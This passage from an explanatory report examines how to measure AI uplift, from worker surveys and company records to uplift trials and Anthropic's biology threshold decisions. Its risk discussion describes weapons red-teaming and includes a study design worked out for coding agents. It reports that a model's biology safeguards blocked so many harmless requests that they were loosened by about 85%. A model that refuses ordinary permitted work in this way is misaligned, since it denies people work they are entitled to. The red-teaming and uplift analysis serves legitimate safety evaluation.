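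Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may like fast progress, but it also invites regulation and could trigger the company's own safety commitments. METR took no payment for the assessment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models. It also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

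### What technical workers report

Surveys take much less work than an eleven-week investigation, and they can cover work that leaves no trace in a company's records. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent thought AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, the median answer was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how the question was worded.

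METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. METR expected higher answers to the second question, because several people have to coordinate their work, but the answers weren't clearly higher. METR also asked what fraction of the value would remain without AI. The answers should have roughly matched those to the first question but were noticeably different, so people evidently don't have a precise number in mind that a well-worded question can bring out.

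Asked about each date in the same wording, respondents put their gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and they expected 2.5x for March 2027. They gave the 2025 figure from memory, so the trend may partly reflect what they now believe about older models.

METR gives several reasons to think the answers are too high. Its own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they know how badly the developers in METR's first trial misjudged their speed. But that trial may have influenced them too much, or AI may be less useful for their work. METR also examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public results of the work for only two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gain.

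The sample is also a weak point. METR recruited many participants through GitHub, university directories and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Half of respondents regularly used Claude Code. People who like AI may be more willing to answer questions about it, although about 70% of participants received payment, which would have attracted some people who are less keen on AI.

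METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. This seems consistent with a large gain from AI, but nobody had to pay, and some people offered more than they earn. The answers are also a poor measure of AI's value to employers. Someone might pay to avoid tedious work even if the company gets nothing extra from it, and someone who produces twice as much for the same wage has little financial reason to pay.

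AI companies have relied on much smaller surveys. Those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its size, framing and lack of detailed questions.

### Were the saved hours already net?

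Workday, which sells personnel and finance software with AI features, reported that 37% of the time employees save with AI goes into rework. In the *Work AI Index* from Glean, which sells an AI assistant that searches a company's own documents, people reported saving 11 hours and spending 6.4 hours on making AI usable. Both companies benefit if customers believe that AI saves a lot of time and that people waste much of it without better tools.

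The net saving is 4.6 hours (11 minus 6.4) only if the 11 hours don't already account for the 6.4. Suppose a report used to take an employee five hours and now takes two, including one spent correcting the AI's draft. Asked how much time AI saved, the employee will probably say three hours, which is already the net saving, so subtracting the hour of corrections would count it twice. If the employee thinks only of the writing, which fell from five hours to one, the answer will be four hours, and the hour of corrections still has to be subtracted. Unless the question specifies which saving it means, some people will answer one way and some the other.

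| Survey | Reported result | Is it already net of the user's own checking? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, value of a month's work | 1.4x to 2x | Yes, if people answer literally |
| METR, speed | 3x | Only if people count checking as part of the task |
| JetBrains | 10 hours saved in a week | Unclear |
| Workday | 37% of saved time lost to rework | No, the 37% still has to come off |
| Glean | 11 hours saved, 6.4 spent | Unclear, so the net saving could be 4.6 hours, 11 or something between |

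Even a perfect answer to any of these questions would leave out the time that colleagues spend on the respondent's AI-assisted work.

### Danish workers' time and pay

Denmark's detailed registers of pay and working hours let economists compare what people say about AI with what happened to their jobs. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked the registers to surveys of 25,000 workers from late 2023 and late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that seemed especially open to AI, such as software development, teaching and journalism.

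Users of AI chatbots estimated that they saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour in a Danish working week. Their pay and recorded hours hardly changed compared with those of other workers, and the data rule out average effects of more than 1%. AI also created new work for some people, including some who didn't use it. Teachers, for example, had to check whether their pupils had used ChatGPT to write their homework. A survey of AI users alone would not include the time this took teachers who don't use AI themselves.

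However, pay is a poor measure of output. If a worker gets more done but the employer keeps the benefit, or if the worker spends the saved time on a longer break, neither pay nor recorded hours will change. The Danish results therefore show that chatbots had little effect on pay and hours by the end of 2024, but they don't rule out gains in productivity. They also predate the widespread use of coding agents, so they provide little evidence about the tools of 2026.

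### How far records and surveys can be reconciled

Both company records and surveys suggest that newer tools help more. Chen and Stratton found larger gains from agents than from assistants, and METR's respondents reported a larger gain for 2026 than for 2025. In both, the gain shrinks as the measure gets closer to what an employer wants. Survey respondents claimed a larger gain in speed than in value, and in the company records, the amount of code increased more than the amount of software.

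Company records and surveys differ on the size of the gain. Finished work in the Jellyfish data rose by at most 12%. If half of the engineers used agents, that would be at most 24% per user. The workers in METR's survey reported gains in value of 40% to 100%. A gain of 100% per user would fit the records only if at most 12% of engineers used agents.

Part of the difference may be real. METR asked enthusiastic users about the tools of early 2026, while the company records end in March 2026 and include many months with older models. Some extra value, such as better tests or a clearer analysis, also doesn't show up as finished tasks. The rest is probably a mixture of overestimated gains and extra work for other people. METR recommends that AI companies also survey managers, who may notice when one engineer's faster work creates more work for several others.

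## What an uplift study should measure and report

Surveys, company records and trials give different figures for uplift partly because they measure different things. The most useful figure depends on the decision somebody has to make.

An employer considering an AI tool needs to know the average net value it would add. If the tool saves half an hour on each of nine tasks and wastes three hours on the tenth, it saves an average of 9 minutes per task. The typical saving of 30 minutes overstates the tool's value, because the employer also pays for the three hours lost on the tenth task.

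Someone forecasting AI progress needs to know how AI affects the pace of research. In September 2026, METR (2026) examined two claims about Claude Opus 5.5: that using it would now dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. Either claim could be true without the other, since a finished model may be much more useful than the tools its developers had. In observations from the same month, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. To use a result about verifiable tasks, a forecaster also needs to know how much of their time researchers spend on them.

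A risk assessor needs to know the chance that at least one person causes serious harm. Suppose a model is useless to 99 out of 100 people who want to carry out an attack but enables the other one to succeed. It raises the group's average chance of success by only one percentage point, yet it causes an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

### More attempts at the same success rate

A simple formula for the risk is

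expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

For example, if ten people attempt an attack over a decade, each has a 1% chance of success, and a success kills 1,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths. If AI makes attempts cheap enough that 30 people try, the expected harm rises to 300 deaths, even though each person's chance of success is still 1%.

The average success rate can fall while the risk rises. Suppose ten skilled attackers each have a 2% chance of success, and AI leads 40 less skilled people to try, each with a 0.5% chance. The average falls from 2% to 0.8%, but the expected number of successful attacks doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

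An uplift trial can't detect this effect, because the researchers decide how many people make an attempt. But they can measure the hours, money and risk of discovery that an attempt involves. They should record these for participants who fail as well as for those who succeed, since would-be attackers don't know in advance whether they will succeed. How many more people would try if an attempt took less time, money or risk depends on their motives, and a trial with volunteers provides little evidence about those. If hardly anyone wants to carry out an attack, such reductions may make little difference.

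### Should a threat assessment subtract the costs of bad advice?

Studies should subtract these costs partly because novices often can't recognise faulty advice. Anthropic asked experts and non-experts to probe Claude Mythos 5.1 for help with weapons, a kind of test called red teaming. People who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some figures for doses and yields were guesses. One such error can ruin a plan that a grader would otherwise score highly. Failed attempts also take time and may expose the attacker.

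Overstating the danger can also lead developers to block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because too many affected harmless requests. Anthropic continued to block work, such as virology and toxicology, that could also help someone cause harm.

However, an attacker may need only one success, and a determined group can keep trying after many failures. It can also recruit someone who notices the model's mistakes. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Checking, fixing and integrating a model's work also takes less effort as tools improve. In cybersecurity, agents already test some of their own claims, so an allowance for human checking that was right in 2025 would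 now be too large.

These arguments apply to different attackers. As an invented example, suppose an attempt without AI takes three months and succeeds 5% of the time. If all of an AI's advice were right, an attempt would take one month and succeed 20% of the time. Because some of the advice is wrong, it takes three months and succeeds 10% of the time. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is as follows:

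| | Attacker with three months | Attacker with three years |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5% | 46% |
| With AI, including the effects of bad advice | 10% | 72% |
| With AI, if all of its advice were right | 49% | Almost 100% |

Ignoring bad advice makes success look almost five times as likely as it is for the attacker with three months. The relative error is much smaller for the attacker with three years, but that attacker also has more failures, which can be dangerous. If each failure had a 10% chance of leading to an arrest, the attacker's 72% chance of success would fall to 48%.

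A threat assessment should estimate the chance that a particular kind of attacker succeeds with the time and money available and before anyone intervenes, rather than subtract hours lost from hours saved. Bad advice lowers this estimate only as far as it hinders that attacker. This also limits what a short trial can show, since an eight-hour trial is most informative about attackers who would give up after about a day.

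### When gross uplift is a safe upper limit

Gross uplift is usually cheaper to measure than net uplift. If experts find that people's plans are no better with AI than without it, a long laboratory trial in which people carry out their plans will probably not show a large effect. Anthropic sometimes skips uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

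A company can also act on a high gross figure without waiting for the net one. Anthropic found it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 had reached its threshold for known weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. This is reasonable when a missed danger would be much worse than an unnecessary safeguard, but gross uplift is not always an upper limit:

- The study may have tested the wrong route. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway doesn't rule out the others.
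- The measured gross uplift may be too low, because participants are inexperienced with AI or the model refuses to help. Refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on some tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without safeguards.
- A model's score when it works alone doesn't limit what a person can do with it. In one exercise with Mythos 5.1, specialists noticed a trade-off between several resistance genes that the model hadn't mentioned.
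- AI can reduce the cost of errors as well as add to it. If writing a plan takes as long with AI as without it, but the AI finds a mistake that would have wasted a month, the gross time saving is zero and the net saving is a month.
- Uplift per attempt puts no limit on the number of attempts.

A small trial can also show no gross uplift by chance when there is some, so a cautious assessor should use the upper end of the confidence interval.

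### Anthropic's biology decisions in late 2026

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with known weapons for people with a basic technical background. A model reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the rare specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and use a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to CB-2, so decisions made before and after the update may not be comparable.

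In September, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, partly because the model had weak original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that take considerable expertise to catch. Anthropic therefore treats the effort of checking the model's work as a reason for lower risk. That makes sense for this threshold, because a team that needs a leading specialist to find the model's mistakes hasn't replaced the specialist, but it is much less reassuring about a team that already has one. Biology experts gave the model's uplift a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. A model can therefore stay below CB-2 and still speed up the most dangerous teams. In its assessment of the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it was uncertain how much the model might accelerate attackers who already had expertise.

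Some of the evidence on Mythos 5.1 was thin. Two of the chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third scored it 0. In another exercise, biologists and people skilled in using language models worked together on plans to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of specialist teams from those of general microbiologists. Because every team had the model, it may have closed most of the gap in expertise, or the gap on this task may have been small to begin with. The exercise's only evidence about work without AI was the participants' own opinion, and seven of nine thought they could not have completed the task.

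Later that month, Anthropic made the same decision about Claude Opus 5.5. The model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that kept the earlier model below CB-2.

In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a task with the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Opus 5.5. If a working day has eight hours and the estimate assumes a team of the same size, Mythos 5.2 made the teams 7.5 times as fast.

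But this is a gross speedup. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the net saving depends on how long a specialist would need to turn one into a workable plan. Suppose a specialist team could write a workable plan from scratch in 40 days, and the model's report takes two days to produce. The team saves eight days if the report takes 30 days to repair, but loses two if it takes 40.

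Across two scenarios, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. That fits the estimate of 15 days, but it shows only that the work would have taken longer, and a delay may not stop a patient attacker.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably hasn't crossed the threshold, but he wants to know what result would have changed the decision, and he doubts that these tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic could address the first point by announcing, before the next exercise, what feasibility score from a team without specialists would count as crossing CB-2. The doubt about sudden jumps is harder to answer, because one user may find a way around a model's weaknesses that none of the testers tried.

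The decisions affected users less than one might expect, because Anthropic also adds safeguards to models below the threshold. It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biology safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos 5.2, which organisations must apply to use, has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. The two have different safeguards, so an uplift figure for one may be wrong for the other, and a study should report which one it tested.

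### What makes uplift trials difficult

The 16 practitioners in the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, which first appeared in March 2026, described nine problems and suggested possible remedies.

| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Tasks are unrealistic or cover only a few pathways | Shared libraries of tasks, with measures of partial success |
| The right comparison is unclear | Common rules for choosing and describing it |
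| The people of interest are hard to recruit | Natural experiments, such as a company's gradual introduction of a tool |
| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Measure skill in advance, provide training, and balance the groups |
| Models change during the study | Access to a fixed version |
| The comparison group uses AI secretly or picks up tips | Monitoring, restricted laptops, and an amnesty for people who admit it afterwards |
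| Participants expect AI to help | Graders and analysts who don't know who had AI |
| Companies keep the details secret | Fuller reports for a limited group of readers |
| Results go out of date | Standard tasks and clear records of what the study tested |

Limited money and time cause several of these problems. One researcher wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers cost too much. Another pointed out that testing a newer model requires new participants, whereas anyone can rerun a benchmark. A third, while preparing a cybersecurity study, found that the same model refused more requests after an update. The experts expected shared task libraries to save a lot of money. One thought introducing a tool gradually was a cheap way to study it, because companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once anyway.

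None of the nine problems specifically concerns the hours people spend checking and repairing AI output. The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) come closer, recommending that researchers log active and idle time, the number of AI queries and the number of revisions. Graders should judge work done with and without AI by the same criteria, without knowing which is which. Researchers should report effects in their original units, with confidence intervals and a comparison of costs and benefits.

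Following all of this would require much larger studies. For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a false-alarm risk of at most 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%. They also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists. To detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations with 80% power, a trial needs about 98 people per group under the usual standard and 166 under the stricter one. The stricter standard's total of 332 people is three times the median of 110 in the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed. Testing whether AI helps one kind of user more than another takes roughly four times as many people, or about 1,300. Only three of the 16 studies had more than 1,000.

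The guidelines acknowledge that some teams will struggle to meet these demands, but warn against adopting only some of them, because a strength in one part of a study can't make up for a flaw in another. They propose templates and training to reduce the effort. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces more reliable studies. If a company choosing a tool won't run a study that meets all the demands, a smaller one that counts the main costs is still useful.

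### A study of one coding agent

Suppose the accounting software company from the first section has 40 developers who use an AI assistant that completes lines of code, and the company is considering a coding agent. The following design would let it measure the agent's net uplift with moderate effort. All the numbers are invented.

1. Fix the quality standard. Before the study starts, the company defines a finished task. The change must do what the request asked, include tests, and be good enough for a colleague to merge. Developers keep working until they meet this standard. If they give up, their hours still count, as do those of whoever finishes the task.

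2. Choose the comparison. The company already has the assistant, so it compares the agent with the assistant. This also gives developers less reason to withhold tasks than a ban on AI would. They list 400 tasks and predict how long each will take, and a computer then randomly assigns half of them to the agent. If a developer abandons the agent and writes the code by hand, the task still counts as an agent task, because the same thing would happen after a purchase.

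3. Vary the users' skill. Half of the developers have worked on the company's code for less than a year, and the other half know it well. Each developer does five tasks with the agent and five with the assistant.

4. Record the model. The company notes the exact version, the settings and the dates, and asks the provider not to change the version during the study. If the provider changes it anyway, the company can compare the results before and after the change.

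5. Log each kind of work separately. Developers record when they are specifying, waiting, checking or repairing. Waiting counts in full only if they do nothing else meanwhile, but the company also records the total time until the task is finished. Logging takes five minutes per task, or 33 hours overall.

6. Grade blind. Two senior developers each assess the same random sample of 100 changes, without names or any note that an AI wrote the code. At 20 minutes per change this takes 67 hours, compared with 267 for all 400. If the agent's changes meet the standard less often, some of the time it saves comes from lower quality.

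7. Follow up missed errors. For 90 days after each change, someone who doesn't know which tool the developer used traces faults to the change that caused them. This takes 40 hours. Everyone who helps to fix a fault records the time it takes, including support staff.

8. Count setup and fees. Training, security approval and configuration take 400 hours. If the company uses the agent for 4,000 tasks in a year before replacing it, setup adds 6 minutes per task.

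The table shows what the company has to record for each cost and the average result in minutes per task. Fees are converted to minutes at $60 an hour, so one dollar equals one minute.

| Cost | What the company has to record | Assistant | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Time spent on instructions and planning | 10 | 20 |
| Writing code or waiting for it | Working time, plus waiting time without other work | 95 | 15 |
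| Checking | The developer's time reading and testing the code | 20 | 35 |
| Repair | Time from finding a fault to fixing it, before merging | 15 | 25 |
| Integration | The colleague's time reviewing and merging | 20 | 26 |
| Missed errors | Everyone's time on later faults, for 90 days | 12 | 21 |
| Setup | Total hours, and the number of tasks they serve | 0 | 6 |
| Fees | Bills for the tool and the model | 1 | 5 |
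| Total | | 173 | 153 |

The agent saves 80 minutes (a 6.3x speedup) if we count only the time to produce code, and 20 minutes (a 1.13x speedup) if we count everything. The company should report both results, because the difference between them shows where to look for improvements. In this example, checking time increases the most.

Both figures also need a confidence interval. If the total time per task has a standard deviation of 80 minutes after adjusting for the developers' predictions, the 95% interval for the net saving is about 4 to 36 minutes. This treats the tasks as independent, and the interval should be wider if the agent's effect differs a lot between developers. The result is significant by the usual standard but not by the stricter one in the guidelines. The stricter standard makes sense for a paper that may influence many other companies. This company risks much less, because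 it can cancel the agent if the results disappoint.

The interval doesn't fully reflect rare faults. If one missed error in the agent group had taken 100 hours to fix instead of 10, the agent would have lost 7 minutes per task instead of saving 20. The company should therefore list each of the faults that took the longest to fix, so that readers can see how much the average depends on them.

Results for groups of users are less certain than the overall average. Suppose the agent saves newcomers 35 minutes per task and experienced developers only 5. The difference is 30 minutes, but its interval runs from about −1 to 61, so it could be due to chance. The company could give the agent to newcomers first and keep collecting data on experienced developers.

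At 4,000 tasks a year, a net saving of 20 minutes per task is worth $80,000 a year. The study's logging, grading and tracing take 140 hours, or about $8,400. But the saving depends on how long the company keeps the agent. If it switches to another tool after three months and has to repeat the setup, the 400 hours of setup are spread over only 1,000 tasks. Setup then adds 24 minutes per task instead of 6, and the net saving falls to 2 minutes.

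The 90-day follow-up also delays the final answer, and the provider may release a new model in the meantime. The company can publish a first estimate when the last task is finished, clearly marked as leaving out later faults, and update it afterwards. The guidelines include a template for such a statement, which here might read:

Across 400 tasks done by 40 developers at one accounting software company, assignment to the agent (version and dates) rather than the company's existing assistant saved an estimated 20 minutes per task (95% interval 4 to 36). The estimate accounts for setup, fees and faults found within 90 days. Applying the result to other companies, tasks or models requires further evidence.

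When a new model arrives, the company can reuse the quality standard, the logging system and the graders' instructions. If it introduces the model to a few teams at a time, in random order, it can compare the teams that have the model with those still waiting. It should measure checking and repair again, because both may have changed.
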